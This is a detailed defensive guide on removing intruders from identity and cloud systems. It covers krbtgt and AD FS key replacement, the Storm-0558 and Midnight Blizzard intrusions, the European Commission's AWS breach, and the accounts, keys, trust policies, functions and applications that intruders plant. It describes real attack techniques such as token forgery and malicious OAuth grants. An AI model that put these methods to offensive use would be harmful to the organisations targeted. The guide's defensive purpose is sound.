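| After the second reset | New key 2 | New key 1 | No |

Tickets last ten hours by default, so in routine maintenance administrators can reset the password once, wait at least that long for the old tickets to expire, and then reset it again with little disruption. During an eviction, this wait is dangerous because the intruder can keep using the stolen key to pose as an administrator and copy the key created by the first reset from a domain controller. That key remains valid after the second reset, as the previous key, so the intruder would still have a way in.

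Two resets in quick succession leave less time for this, but they also invalidate every genuine ticket at once, and some services may need restarting before they work again. Administrators still have to wait for the first reset to reach all the domain controllers. A controller that is switched off will still accept the stolen key when it comes back, until it receives the changes.

CISA's plan reduces the danger by disconnecting the network from the internet before the first reset, which makes the gap much harder for an outside intruder to use. But under the plan, agencies reset krbtgt before they rebuild their infected machines. If one of those machines is a domain controller, malware on it could have copied both new keys, and the agency should repeat the double reset after the rebuild.

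### What replacement leaves behind

A new signing key stops future forgeries at every service that has dropped the old one, but it does not remove access the forger has already obtained. For example, the forger may have used a forged assertion to obtain a refresh token, which Entra ID will continue to accept, so Microsoft's procedure ends with revoking refresh tokens. Any account or application secret that the forger created while posing as an administrator also remains.

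Microsoft adds that, after a compromise, a company should revoke and replace the separate certificates that encrypt web traffic to AD FS and to the proxy servers in front of it. An intruder who controlled those servers could have copied the certificates' private keys too.

Replacing the key is also futile while the intruder remains on the AD FS server, because they can copy the new key as easily as the old one. Mathew describes a 2026 exercise in which Mandiant staff played the attackers and showed how this might go unnoticed. The organisation had turned off automatic certificate renewal, and someone had replaced the AD FS signing certificate by hand. AD FS was using the new certificate, but its configuration database still listed the expired one, which Mathew calls a "ghost".

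Mandiant's team first recovered the ghost certificate's key, but Entra ID rejected the tokens they forged with it. They then recovered the current key from a protected store in Windows itself, which anyone with the highest privileges on the server can access. With this key they forged a sign-in for a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant, and Entra ID accepted it.

The manual replacement had made the old key useless, but the outdated record could mislead the defenders. Anyone who looked only at the database would have seen the wrong certificate and missed the theft of the real key. Mathew also explains that AD FS uses the same Windows store after automatic renewals, so a company without a ghost record is still exposed if an intruder takes full control of the server. The finding comes from a single exercise, and Mathew limits some of the technical observations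 to that environment, though he says the underlying configuration is common.

To fix the ghost, Mathew recommends updating the AD FS configuration whenever someone installs a certificate by hand, then comparing the configuration, the certificates installed on the server, and the information AD FS publishes to other services. Windows may also log event 385, a warning about a certificate's validity in AD FS, which defenders should investigate if it appears after a replacement.

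The best protection for the key is a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs data on request without releasing the key. Both Microsoft and Mathew recommend one. An intruder on the server might still use the module to sign forged assertions, but they couldn't take the key, so they could no longer do so once defenders removed them from the server.

Attackers can also steal signing keys through Active Directory. AD FS stores the secrets that protect its signing keys in a container there, and if the container's permissions are too loose, an attacker can read it and recover the keys. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* explains that Windows updates from 13 October 2026 correct these permissions automatically unless an administrator opts out. By then attackers had reportedly been using the flaw for months. *Threat Hunt Plan* (2026), by the security consultancy 1898 & Co., noted that CISA had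 added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 14 July and given federal agencies two weeks to fix it. Correcting the permissions doesn't cancel a key that someone has already copied, so a company that finds it had loose permissions should consider replacing its signing certificate as well, particularly if it can't tell who read the container.

### Keeping federation or cutting it

Given all this work, a company may prefer to drop AD FS and have Entra ID check its users' sign-ins directly. Entra ID then stops accepting assertions from AD FS for those users, so a stolen AD FS key is useless there, even if the company hasn't replaced every certificate. Mathew notes that moving away from AD FS removes this line of attack.

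Moving off AD FS may require staff to register new sign-in methods, and older applications may depend on features that only AD FS provides. The company also has to move each of the other services that trust AD FS. Until it does, the stolen key works at those services, so the company still needs to replace it. Some organisations prefer to run their own identity provider so that they can keep working if their cloud provider has an outage.

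There is a good case for cutting the AD FS link during an eviction, at least temporarily, as CISA's plan does. The defenders can then work in a tenant that doesn't depend on a directory they no longer trust. They still need to review the tenant's other federation links, because any that the intruder added would keep working.

Whether to restore the link afterwards depends mainly on how well the company can protect AD FS. Mathew recommends guarding AD FS servers as closely as domain controllers and giving their administrators dedicated workstations. A company that would do this and has many services relying on AD FS can reasonably keep it. A small company that uses AD FS only to reach Microsoft 365 gains little for the risk and would probably do better to retire it.

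### Storm-0558 and a key that customers could not replace

An organisation that leaves AD FS relies on Microsoft's signing keys instead, and intruders have stolen one of those too. In May and June 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The group took more than 60,000 emails from one agency, according to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

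Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumers' personal accounts. Tokens signed with it should not have opened government mailboxes. But Microsoft's email service failed to check properly whether a key was meant for consumers or for organisations, so it accepted the forged tokens for both.

The victims could use almost none of the measures in this section. They didn't hold the key, so they couldn't replace it, and resetting their own passwords or certificates would not have helped. They also had no second log to compare, because Microsoft ran both the system that should have issued the tokens and the one that accepted them. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because it paid for a more detailed log of mailbox activity and had written its own alert for unusual access. Microsoft then blocked the stolen key for everyone. The customers mostly had to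 establish what the intruders had read.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, investigated the case. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. The board also found that Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, so a key from 2016 was still valid in 2023.

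Neither the Board nor Microsoft could establish how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. In September 2023 Microsoft proposed that the key had leaked into a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, and that the intruders had found it through an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. Mascellino's description of the key as "exposed by mistake" is more definite than the Board's evidence supports.

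Microsoft moved its keys to better protected systems, which should help. But it didn't know how the thieves got the first key, so it couldn't rule out that they could steal the replacement the same way.

### What NIST and CISA recommend

NIST and CISA responded to both incidents with joint guidance, NIST Interagency Report 8587. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September 2026. The report covers cloud providers and the organisations that buy from them. Mascellino notes that following it is voluntary. Some of its requirements depend on a system's impact level, the US government's rating (low, moderate or high) of how much harm a breach would cause.

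Each signing key should work only within the narrowest sensible boundary. A key that is valid outside a federally authorised environment must not sign tokens inside one. Every token must also name its audience (the service it is for), and services must reject tokens that don't. If Microsoft's email service had enforced the boundary rule, Storm-0558 could not have used the consumer key to access government mailboxes.

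NIST and CISA say organisations should replace signing keys for high-impact systems at least every 90 days, and all others within a year. Access and identity tokens should last an hour at most. Short token lifetimes help against someone who steals a token, but do little against someone with the signing key, who can make new ones as they expire. Replacing keys on schedule limits how long a stolen key is useful, even if nobody has noticed the theft. However, a thief who copies a high-impact key on the day it comes into use could still read email with it for 90 days. Annual replacement would have retired Microsoft's 2016 key years before the 2023 intrusion, although thieves with continuing access to Microsoft's systems might have taken a newer key instead.

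Systems at moderate impact and above must keep their signing keys in dedicated hardware or isolated storage, and never permanently on the servers that use them. High-impact systems must also do the signing in an isolated environment. An AD FS server that holds its key in the ordinary Windows store, like the one in Mandiant's exercise, would not meet this standard. Of all the recommendations, the storage requirement would probably have hindered the SolarWinds intruders most, because they had to copy a key from a victim's systems before they could forge tokens elsewhere.

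Pogorelec reports that the guidance also covers revoking tokens. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote it, said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that organisations should fully invalidate and destroy old keys once they have rotated them out of use. For AD FS, invalidating a key means checking Entra ID and every other service that trusted it, and destroying it means finding any copies in backups and on retired servers.

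## Finding accounts, devices and cloud keys the intruder created

After replacing a stolen signing key, defenders still have to find whatever the intruder set up while posing as an administrator. These additions are hard to spot because they often look like the work of staff.

AWS's Threat Technique Catalog describes what the company's incident responders see intruders do in customers' accounts. AWS launched it in June 2025 and updates it every quarter, according to fwd:cloudsec (2026), a cloud security conference. The catalogue leaves out techniques that are theoretical or known only from researchers' work, so it is a good guide to where to look first. AWS notes that it doesn't include everything its responders have observed. The catalogue's page on keeping access, *Persistence*, lists 19 techniques.

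### The logs that record additions

Microsoft, AWS and Google each log administrative changes. The built-in history in AWS's log, CloudTrail, goes back 90 days and covers one Region (a geographic division of AWS) at a time. Older records are available only if the customer had already set up a separate, continuing log. CloudTrail records most changes to users and roles under the Northern Virginia Region, so a defender who checks only the Region where the company runs its servers, such as Frankfurt, could miss every new user. Microsoft's Entra ID keeps its audit log for 30 days on paid licences unless the customer exports it. Google Cloud keeps records of administrative changes for 400 days, and customers can't turn this logging off.

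The table gives the main log entries for each kind of addition.

| Addition | Entra ID | AWS CloudTrail | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or revived account | Add user; Enable account | CreateUser; CreateLoginProfile | Workspace or Cloud Identity admin log (people); CreateServiceAccount (programs) |
| Group or role change | Add member to group; Add member to role | AddUserToGroup; AttachUserPolicy; CreatePolicyVersion | SetIamPolicy |
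| Sign-in method or device | User registered security info; Add device | EnableMFADevice | Workspace or Cloud Identity user log |
| Guest | Invite external user | No guest accounts | SetIamPolicy |
| Access key | Secrets on applications | CreateAccessKey; UpdateAccessKey | CreateServiceAccountKey |
| Trust in an outside account | Changes to partner relationships | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy; CreateRole | SetIamPolicy |
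| Function that recreates access | Azure activity log | CreateFunction; PutRule | Logs for functions and scheduled jobs |

Administrators cause all of these entries in the course of ordinary work, so the hard part is deciding which ones the intruder caused.

### New and revived accounts

A company with 2,000 employees might create ten accounts in a normal week, so one created by an intruder will attract little attention, especially if it is named like an account for backup or monitoring software. The best check is to compare accounts with records kept outside the identity system, such as the personnel department's list of who has joined. Any account that doesn't match an employee, a contractor or a documented program needs an explanation.

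An intruder can also revive the account of someone who has left the organization. AWS points out that the original user is no longer there to notice odd activity. A search for new users would miss these accounts, so defenders should also look for accounts that were re-enabled, restored or given a new password.

Defenders should first disable a suspicious account to preserve evidence, then delete it permanently once they have copied that evidence. After an ordinary deletion, Entra ID lets administrators restore the user for 30 days, so an intruder who still controls an administrator's account could do so too. If the account came from an on-premises directory, defenders need to remove it there, or the next synchronisation may bring it back.

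An intruder who controls the on-premises directory can also use synchronisation to take over an existing cloud account, by making an on-premises account match it. In 2026 Microsoft blocked one form of this for cloud users with privileged roles, but not for ordinary users.

AWS customers should also look for whole new AWS accounts. A company can group several accounts into one organisation, and an intruder with enough rights can add an account to it. AWS warns that the customer's existing detection may not cover the new account.

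### Changes to groups and roles

An intruder can promote an account they already control instead of creating a new administrator. Adding the account to a group may be enough, because groups can give their members permissions. The log might show that someone added a user to "Finance Tools", which looks harmless unless the reader knows that the group can manage the company's servers.

AWS defines permissions in documents called policies. AWS's *Account Manipulation*, in its part on added roles, describes an intruder creating a new version of an existing policy. The account still has the same policies attached under the same names, so a defender has to read their contents to see the change. To undo it, the defender restores the earlier version and deletes the intruder's. In Google Cloud, permissions granted on a folder or on the whole organisation pass down to the projects inside it, so a review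 of one project's own policy can miss a grant made higher up.

For most other changes, defenders remove the group membership or role assignment. They should also check what the account did while it had the extra rights, since it may have created something else. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, may raise an alert if a permission change is unusual for the account that made it.

### Sign-in methods and devices

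People often replace their phones, so a newly registered phone looks routine. A registration a few minutes after a sign-in from an unfamiliar address is more suspicious. The simplest test is to ask the account's owner whether they registered the phone. This should be done in person or by calling a number the company already had, because an intruder may be reading the owner's messages.

Defenders can easily overlook "app passwords", which Entra ID can give users for old devices that don't support multi-factor authentication. An intruder who adds one can avoid the second check, and the app password may still work after the user's main password changes, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1098.001 Additional Cloud Credentials*. Defenders should delete unexplained app passwords along with unexplained phones.

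In Entra ID, an intruder may also register a computer, which can help them get past rules that admit only devices the company knows. Defenders disable and then delete the computer's record.

AWS lets each IAM user have up to eight multi-factor devices, according to AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity*, so an intruder can add one without interrupting the owner's sign-ins. The device supplies only the second factor, so the intruder also needs the password. Removing the device and changing the password takes away both factors.

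### Guest accounts

A guest signs in with an account from another organisation, which checks the guest's password. Companies invite suppliers and consultants as guests, so a guest account that an intruder created can pass for one of theirs. The company can't reset the guest's password, but it can delete the guest's account from its own tenant. For each guest, an employee should be able to explain why the guest needs access.

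Defenders should also check the tenant's guest permissions setting. Microsoft offers three levels, the highest of which gives guests the same access as members. An intruder could change this setting to increase every guest's access at once without inviting anyone, and deleting a suspicious guest would not undo the change.

In Google Cloud, an administrator can add an outside Google account directly to a project's policy without creating a guest account. Defenders therefore search the policies for addresses that don't belong to the company and remove any they can't explain.

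### Access keys on existing users

AWS allows each IAM user two access keys so that staff can create a new key, switch a program to it and delete the old one without interrupting the program. An intruder's extra key can therefore look like part of an unfinished replacement. Google Cloud allows up to ten keys for each service account (an identity that a program uses), so an extra one may stand out even less.

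Defenders should look for reactivated keys as well as new ones. The part of AWS's *Account Manipulation* on added credentials also covers a new console password for an IAM user, which is suspicious if only a program uses that user.

One useful sign is a user creating an access key for another user. *AWS IAM User Created Access Keys For Another User*, a detection rule from the security company Elastic published on detection.fyi, flags this. It recommends searching for everything done with the new key and reviewing changes to policies, groups and trust around the same time. Administrators create keys for other users too, so the rule will produce false alarms.

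AWS tells customers to replace an exposed key, deactivate the original, check that their application still works, and then delete the original. Defenders can delete a key the intruder created as soon as they have recorded its identifier. Under the UK Ministry of Justice's *AWS credentials Remediation Process*, staff go further and delete all of the affected user's keys, disable any password, and attach a policy that denies everything while they work. The policy is worth adding because the intruder may have used the key to get temporary credentials, which can keep working for up to 36 hours after the key is deleted.

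### Roles that trust an outside account

An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. It has no password or access key of its own. Its trust policy lists who may use it, and the list can include other AWS accounts.

AWS's *What the March 2026 Threat Technique Catalog update means* (2026) reports that intruders increasingly edit the trust policy of an existing role to add an account they control. This change doesn't trigger the alerts many companies have for new roles. The intruder can then assume the role from their own AWS account, so deleting every access key in the victim's account would not stop them.

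A role that trusts another account can be legitimate. Companies use such roles to give outside monitoring services access, and AWS creates one by default in some of a customer's accounts, as AWS's *Trusted Relationship* explains. A trust policy may identify an outside account only by a 12-digit number, which a company can check quickly if it keeps a list of its suppliers' account numbers. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can list the roles that outsiders can use.

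To remove this access, defenders take the intruder's account out of the role's trust policy. They must also end any session the intruder has already opened, but can keep the role if the business needs it. In Microsoft's cloud, the nearest equivalent is a partner company with delegated administrator rights. Defenders should check whether the organisation still uses each partner, and end the relationship if it doesn't.

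### Functions that recreate access

Cloud customers can run small programs, called functions, without managing a server. A function can run on a schedule, in response to an event, or when it receives a request from the internet. AWS has seen intruders create functions that make a new administrator on request. Another kind adds a credential to each new user, which could give the intruder access to the accounts that defenders create during an eviction to replace compromised ones.

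Large companies may have hundreds of cloud functions for routine jobs such as resizing images and deleting old files. Defenders can narrow the search by looking for functions with permission to create users, keys or roles, since few legitimate ones need it. They need to check every Region, including those the company doesn't use. They should also review code changes to existing functions, because an intruder may alter a legitimate one.

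If the defenders delete the extra administrator first, the function can create another. They should turn off whatever triggers the function, delete the function or restore its original code, and only then remove the accounts and keys it created.

### Following the log or comparing two states

AWS's *Eradication* describes the aim as returning an account to a "known safe state". Defenders have two main ways to find what to remove. They can start with a credential they know the intruder used, list every logged action taken with it, and do the same for each account or key created through those actions. Or they can compare the current accounts, keys and settings with a copy saved before the intrusion, and investigate every difference.

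Suppose a company discovers an intruder in its AWS account on 30 September. Its log goes back to 2 July, and the earliest suspicious activity in it is the use of a developer's stolen key on 10 September. The company therefore trusts an inventory from 1 September, which covers users, keys and roles, including trust policies, but not functions. In fact, the intruder arrived in June and also has an administrator's password.

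| What the intruder did | Following the developer's key | Comparing with the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June: added a key to the backup user | Missed, because the log entry has expired | Missed, because the inventory already includes the key |
| 12 September: created a user with the developer's key, and deleted it the next day | Found | Missed, because the user existed on neither date |
| 14 September: used the developer's key to make a role trust an outside account | Found | Found |
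| 15 September: used the administrator's password to add a key to a reporting user | Missed, because another account made the change | Found |
| 16 September: used the developer's key to create a function that makes administrators | Found | Missed, because the inventory omits functions |

Four of these additions still give the intruder access. Each method finds two of them, and together they find three.

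A deleted user no longer gives the intruder access, but the intruder may have used it to copy data or create other resources. AWS's *Indicator Removal* says that intruders delete users and roles to mislead responders and slow them down.

The company could also review every addition in the log, whoever made it. That would reveal the key from 15 September, but staff would also have to check a lot of ordinary work. It makes sense to run the comparison early, because investigators can start a new log search from each unexplained difference. Here the key on the reporting user would lead them to the administrator's account, which they had no other reason to suspect.

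Neither method finds the key from June. To find it, the company has to account for every existing credential, however old. AWS's credential report lists each user's keys and their ages. It would show a second key on the backup user, and the staff who run the backups would know that their script needs only one. This is slow in a large organisation, but it doesn't depend on old logs or on guessing correctly when the intruder arrived.

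Microsoft now provides a comparison tool for Entra ID called Entra Backup and Recovery. According to Microsoft, it copies the tenant's main settings and accounts once a day. A defender can choose a copy and request a report of everything that has changed since it was made. Microsoft estimates that the first report takes up to an hour to start in a tenant with fewer than 50,000 objects.

The main weakness of Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery is that it keeps only seven days of history. Microsoft raised the limit from five days when it made the tool generally available, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data*. If an intruder created an account ten days ago, every backup includes it. A 30-day version was still in development in September, according to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM567885* (2026). Until it arrives, a company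 would do well to export its own inventory every month and store it where its ordinary administrators can't change it.

The tool's coverage is also incomplete. It includes users, groups, applications and the guest setting, and Microsoft's documentation has named AI agents' accounts since August, according to *Backup, difference report, and recovery model in Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery* (2026). Microsoft's list does not include registered devices or the sign-in methods each user has added, so defenders have to check those separately. The tool only soft-deletes the added accounts it removes, so they can still be restored.

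AWS Config can keep a history of users, roles and other AWS resources for several years. A company needs to have turned it on before the intrusion to have an earlier record to compare with the current one.

### The European Commission's cloud breach

In March 2026 an intruder added an access key to an existing user in the AWS account behind europa.eu, the European Commission's public website platform. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, published an account of the breach with the Commission's agreement. (The Commission detected a later, AI-driven attack on 22 October, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).)

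The intruder obtained an AWS key on 19 March. CERT-EU has high confidence that the intruder got it through a tampered version of Trivy, a security scanner that the Commission had received through normal software updates. The key carried management rights over the Commission's other AWS accounts. The intruder searched for more secrets the same day, and used the stolen key to create a new key, which CERT-EU believes was meant to help the intruder avoid detection.

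The Commission's security staff received their first alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft. The alerts pointed to possible misuse of AWS's programming interfaces, a possible account compromise and an unusual amount of network traffic. On 25 March the Commission secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones. (CERT-EU mentions one new key in its narrative but several in its list of response actions.) If the Commission had dealt only with the stolen key, the intruder could have kept using a new one.

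By then the intruder had taken data that ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen files, released on 28 March. The data came to 91.7 GB compressed, or 340 GB uncompressed, and related to websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service. Of these, 42 were inside the Commission and at least 29 were other EU bodies.

On 30 March a Commission spokesman said the stolen data was already public, according to Agence Europe's *New cyber attack targeting europa.eu platform* (2026). CERT-EU's account, which SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) dates to 2–3 April, contradicts this. CERT-EU found names, usernames and email addresses in the data, along with at least 51,992 files of outgoing email. Most of the emails were automatic notices with little content, but some may include messages from members of the public.

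The Commission disabled the keys within about a day of the first alerts, so most of the delay came before detection. An alert for new keys on existing users might have revealed the intruder sooner, if someone had recognised that a key wasn't a routine replacement. CERT-EU now advises other organisations to search CloudTrail for such keys.

CERT-EU had found no sign that the intruder moved into the Commission's other AWS accounts, but the stolen key's management rights could have allowed it. A thorough search would therefore cover the roles, functions and access keys in every account the key could manage.

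## Removing malicious applications and permissions: Midnight Blizzard

An intruder can keep access through a malicious application even after defenders have removed every suspicious user, device and access key. Applications sign in with their own secrets and often run unattended, so a malicious one can go unnoticed for weeks. On 12 January 2024 Microsoft discovered that intruders had been using applications they had created to read its employees' email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments attribute it to the SVR, the Russian intelligence service behind the SolarWinds campaign.

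Microsoft (2024) announced the breach a week later and said it had begun in late November 2023. The intruders had read a very small percentage of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and security and legal staff. They seem to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

### How the intruders reached the mailboxes

An old account in Microsoft's separate test tenant had no multi-factor authentication. The intruders found its password with a password spray, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. They kept the number of accounts and attempts low to avoid triggering a lockout. They also sent their traffic through home internet connections, so it came from addresses that ordinary people use.

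The test tenant contained an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate tenant. The intruders took over this application, created new ones, and used the old one to give the new ones access to corporate mail. Microsoft published these steps on 25 January 2024 but left out some of the technical detail. A week later, Robbins (2024), in *Microsoft Breach*, used Entra ID's permission rules to work out much of what was missing. (Robbins is a researcher at the security company SpecterOps.)

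| Step | What Microsoft stated | What Robbins inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter the test tenant | The intruders guessed the password of an old account | Nothing further |
| 2. Take over the old test application | They "compromised" it | They added a new credential to its registration |
| 3. Cross into the corporate tenant | The application had elevated access there | It had a service principal there, very likely as powerful as a Global Administrator |
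| 4. Create new applications | They created more applications | These could have been in the test tenant or in another tenant they controlled |
| 5. Create a new user in the corporate tenant | The user consented to the new applications | The consent gave each new application a service principal in the corporate tenant |
| 6. Open the mailboxes | The old application granted the new ones a role called full_access_as_app | The old application probably held a permission called AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All |
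| 7. Read the mail | They signed in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, as the new applications | They could read every mailbox and had full control of the tenant |

The old application very likely held one of a few very powerful rights. Entra ID requires an application to hold one of them before it can grant such a role to another application, and Microsoft said that the old application granted the role. Robbins is less sure which of those rights it held.

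The inference in step 2 is weaker, because the intruders might have found an existing secret instead of adding one. Defenders can spot an added secret in the application's settings, but they can't tell from those settings whether someone has copied an existing one.

The intruders could have controlled the entire tenant, but according to Microsoft, they used their access only to get to the mail.

If Robbins is right, the old application could have granted itself the mailbox role, so the intruders didn't need new applications. They probably wanted a backup way in. Microsoft notes that intruders use applications to keep their access after losing the account they started with, and resetting the test account's password would have left every application working.

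Microsoft found the activity by reviewing logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read mail. Searching for known hostile network addresses would have helped little because the home connections the attacker used changed so often.

### One application in two tenants

An application's secrets usually belong to its registration, while its permissions belong to its service principal (called an "enterprise application" in Microsoft's administration pages) in each tenant. A secret on the registration therefore works in every tenant that uses the application. If the intruders added a secret to Microsoft's old test application, they could have done so in the test tenant without changing any secret in the corporate one.

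Compass Security, a Swiss security company, points out that an organisation has no direct control over application credentials in someone else's tenant. The organisation also can't limit these applications' sign-ins to certain network addresses, because conditional access rules don't apply to them.

The table gives the effect of five possible clean-up steps in Microsoft's position, each taken alone.

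| Action | What it ends | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the user who consented | The user's own sign-ins | The new applications, with the mailbox role the old one granted them |
| Delete an added secret from the old application | Sign-ins with that secret | The old application's other secrets, and the new applications |
| Delete the old application's registration | The registration and its service principal in the test tenant | Its service principal in the corporate tenant, and the new applications |
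| Delete the old application's service principal in the corporate tenant | Its access to the corporate tenant | The new applications |
| Delete one new application's service principal | That application's access | The other new applications, and the old one, which can grant the mailbox role again |

Microsoft confirms that deleting an application's registration leaves its service principals in other tenants. Those service principals can't use the deleted registration's secrets, but they keep their permissions. A service principal can also have its own secret, which is why CISA's Sparrow tool looked for new credentials on both objects. According to Microsoft's *Delete application*, anyone with enough rights can restore a registration within 30 days of deletion. An intruder who still controlled an administrator account in the test tenant might restore the application and find its permissions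 in the corporate tenant intact.

The victim cannot delete a registration that belongs to another company or to an intruder's tenant, but deleting the service principal is enough to end the application's access to the victim's tenant. A user could bring the service principal back by approving the application again, so defenders should also restrict who can give consent.

### Finding the applications that matter

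Defenders should begin by listing every application in every tenant the organisation owns, including test tenants. For each application, they should record the tenant where it is registered, the employee responsible for it, and the accounts Entra ID lists as its owners. Owners can add secrets to the application. If an intruder has assigned ownership to an account they control, they can add a new secret as soon as defenders delete the last one.

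Robbins identifies an outside application by comparing its home tenant's identifier with the organisation's own. When Robbins wrote, Microsoft's web pages didn't display this identifier, or the names of some important permissions, without extra work. Robbins suggested gathering them with free tools such as BloodHound and ROADtools. An outside application with powerful rights may be legitimate, and Robbins gives products from Okta and Quest as examples.

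Responders then rank the applications by what they can do. Delegated permissions let an application act for a signed-in user, and it can do no more than that user can. Application permissions let it act as itself, often across the whole organisation, so applications that have them deserve attention first.

The names of permissions don't reliably show how powerful they are. AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All lets an application grant permissions to itself or to others, and Robbins treats it, along with RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, as equal to Global Administrator. Directory.ReadWrite.All sounds broader and lets an application create users, but it doesn't let the application grant permissions.

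Both of these are permissions on Microsoft Graph, the main interface that programs use to read and change data in Microsoft's cloud. Robbins recommends starting the search there. This would have found the old test application, if Robbins is right about its permission, but it could have missed the new ones, because their mailbox role belonged to Exchange Online. Microsoft therefore tells defenders to look for full_access_as_app and EWS.AccessAsUser.All, another permission that Midnight Blizzard has used to read mail. It also tells them to check Exchange's own settings for the ApplicationImpersonation role, which lets an application act as a mailbox's owner.

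For each powerful application, defenders then check every secret and certificate on both the service principal and the registration. They should be able to match each one to a program that uses it and a person who added it. Microsoft also has an alert for applications that start making many more mailbox requests within a few days of getting a new credential. The security company Red Canary suggests looking for dormant applications that start sending email or opening files, and giving extra scrutiny to AI writing assistants, which often request more access than they need.

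Suppose a company finds 640 service principals in its main tenant, and 70 of them have application permissions that cover the whole organisation. Staff can account for 66 of the 70 and all of their secrets, leaving four that they cannot fully account for.

| Application | Where its registration is | What it can do | What investigators find | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll sync | Main tenant | Create users | It has two secrets, and the payroll team knows of one | Delete the unknown secret and keep the application |
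| Old test tool | The company's test tenant | Grant permissions to any application | Nobody uses it, but it gained a secret last month | Remove it from both tenants |
| Mail Archive | An unknown outside tenant | Read every mailbox | An unfamiliar user approved it last month | Remove the application and the user |
| Contract scanner | A former supplier's tenant | Read every mailbox | The contract ended two years ago | Remove the application |

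The company should deal with the old test tool before removing Mail Archive. Otherwise, the intruder could use the tool to give another application the same access.

Deleting a secret from the payroll application is also not enough, because the intruder may have used the application to create users. Microsoft's incident responders follow such leads by searching the logs for every account, address and application connected with a malicious one. Microsoft says they continue until they find no new events or compromised identities, much as CISA's responders map credentials from system to system.

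### Withdrawing, disabling and deleting

Before changing anything, defenders should save a copy of the application's settings, permissions and logs. They should then withdraw its permissions, starting with any that let it grant access to others. They should check its administrator roles in Entra ID, the permissions and consent grants on its service principal, and its roles in Exchange. An application that loses its mailbox permission in Entra ID might still be able to read mail through Exchange.

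If the business needs the application, defenders can replace its permission with a narrower one. Exchange Online can limit an application to particular mailboxes, so defenders could restrict a program that files invoices to the accounts department's mailboxes.

The next step is to disable the application. Until recently, administrators had to use the setting described in Microsoft's *Disable user sign-in for an application*, which stops Entra ID from issuing tokens for the application. In February 2026, Microsoft made a new option, deactivation, generally available. According to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM545894*, deactivating an application stops it and its service principals in every tenant from getting new tokens. A company that owns a test tenant could therefore deactivate an application there and stop it in the main tenant too. If someone else owns the registration, the company can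 deactivate the service principal in its own tenant.

Deactivating an application doesn't cancel the access tokens it already has, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026) notes. If a malicious application gets a one-hour token at 13:50 and the defenders deactivate the application at 14:00, it could keep reading mail until 14:50. They should also check the mail logs from 14:00 to 14:50.

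If responders withdraw an application's permissions before deactivating it, an intruder who still controls an administrator's account can reactivate the application, but it comes back without its access. When an application is clearly malicious and is reading mail, though, it makes more sense to deactivate it at once and withdraw its permissions afterwards. Deactivation keeps the configuration intact, so investigators lose little by doing it early. For this reason, Microsoft recommends considering deactivation before deletion during a security incident.

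Finally, defenders delete the service principal and, if they own it, the registration. Administrators can restore a deleted service principal or user for 30 days, so this deletion should be permanent too. Defenders should also delete any user the intruder created to approve the application.

### What the intruders did with the stolen mail

On 19 January 2024, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the intruders had reached its source code, production systems or customers' environments. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. It still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

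The stolen mail contained several kinds of secrets, including some that customers had sent to Microsoft, and the group was trying to use them. It had also increased some of its other activity, with up to ten times as many password sprays in February as in January. Removing the malicious applications could stop the group from reading more mail but could not protect passwords or keys in messages it had already copied.

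CISA responded with emergency directive *ED 24-02*, issued on 2 April 2024 and made public on 11 April. It applied to federal civilian agencies whose correspondence with Microsoft the group had stolen. Microsoft agreed to give agencies details of the stolen messages that contained secrets, such as passwords.

Agencies had to act immediately on any token, password or key that they knew or suspected the group had. By 30 April they had to reset the credentials in the applications concerned, deactivate applications they no longer used, and check the logs for misuse. They also had to work out the full content of their stolen correspondence and assess the harm it could do. This was sensible because agencies might find secrets that Microsoft had missed, which they then had to handle in the same way.

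The directive covered only federal agencies, though CISA (2024) warned that the theft might have affected other organisations too. A company that had emailed a password to Microsoft's support staff had to search its own sent mail or rely on Microsoft to find the message and get in touch. CISA retired this directive and nine others in January 2026. TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* reported that CISA considered each one either successfully implemented or covered by a standing directive.

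### Clearing out unused applications and tenants

Microsoft said that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require multi-factor authentication. It also began removing old applications and tenants as part of a wider security programme started in November 2023.

By September 2024, Microsoft had removed about 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that the tenant total had reached 6.3 million. Its *Securing our future* (July 2026) reports a total of 1.4 million applications removed.

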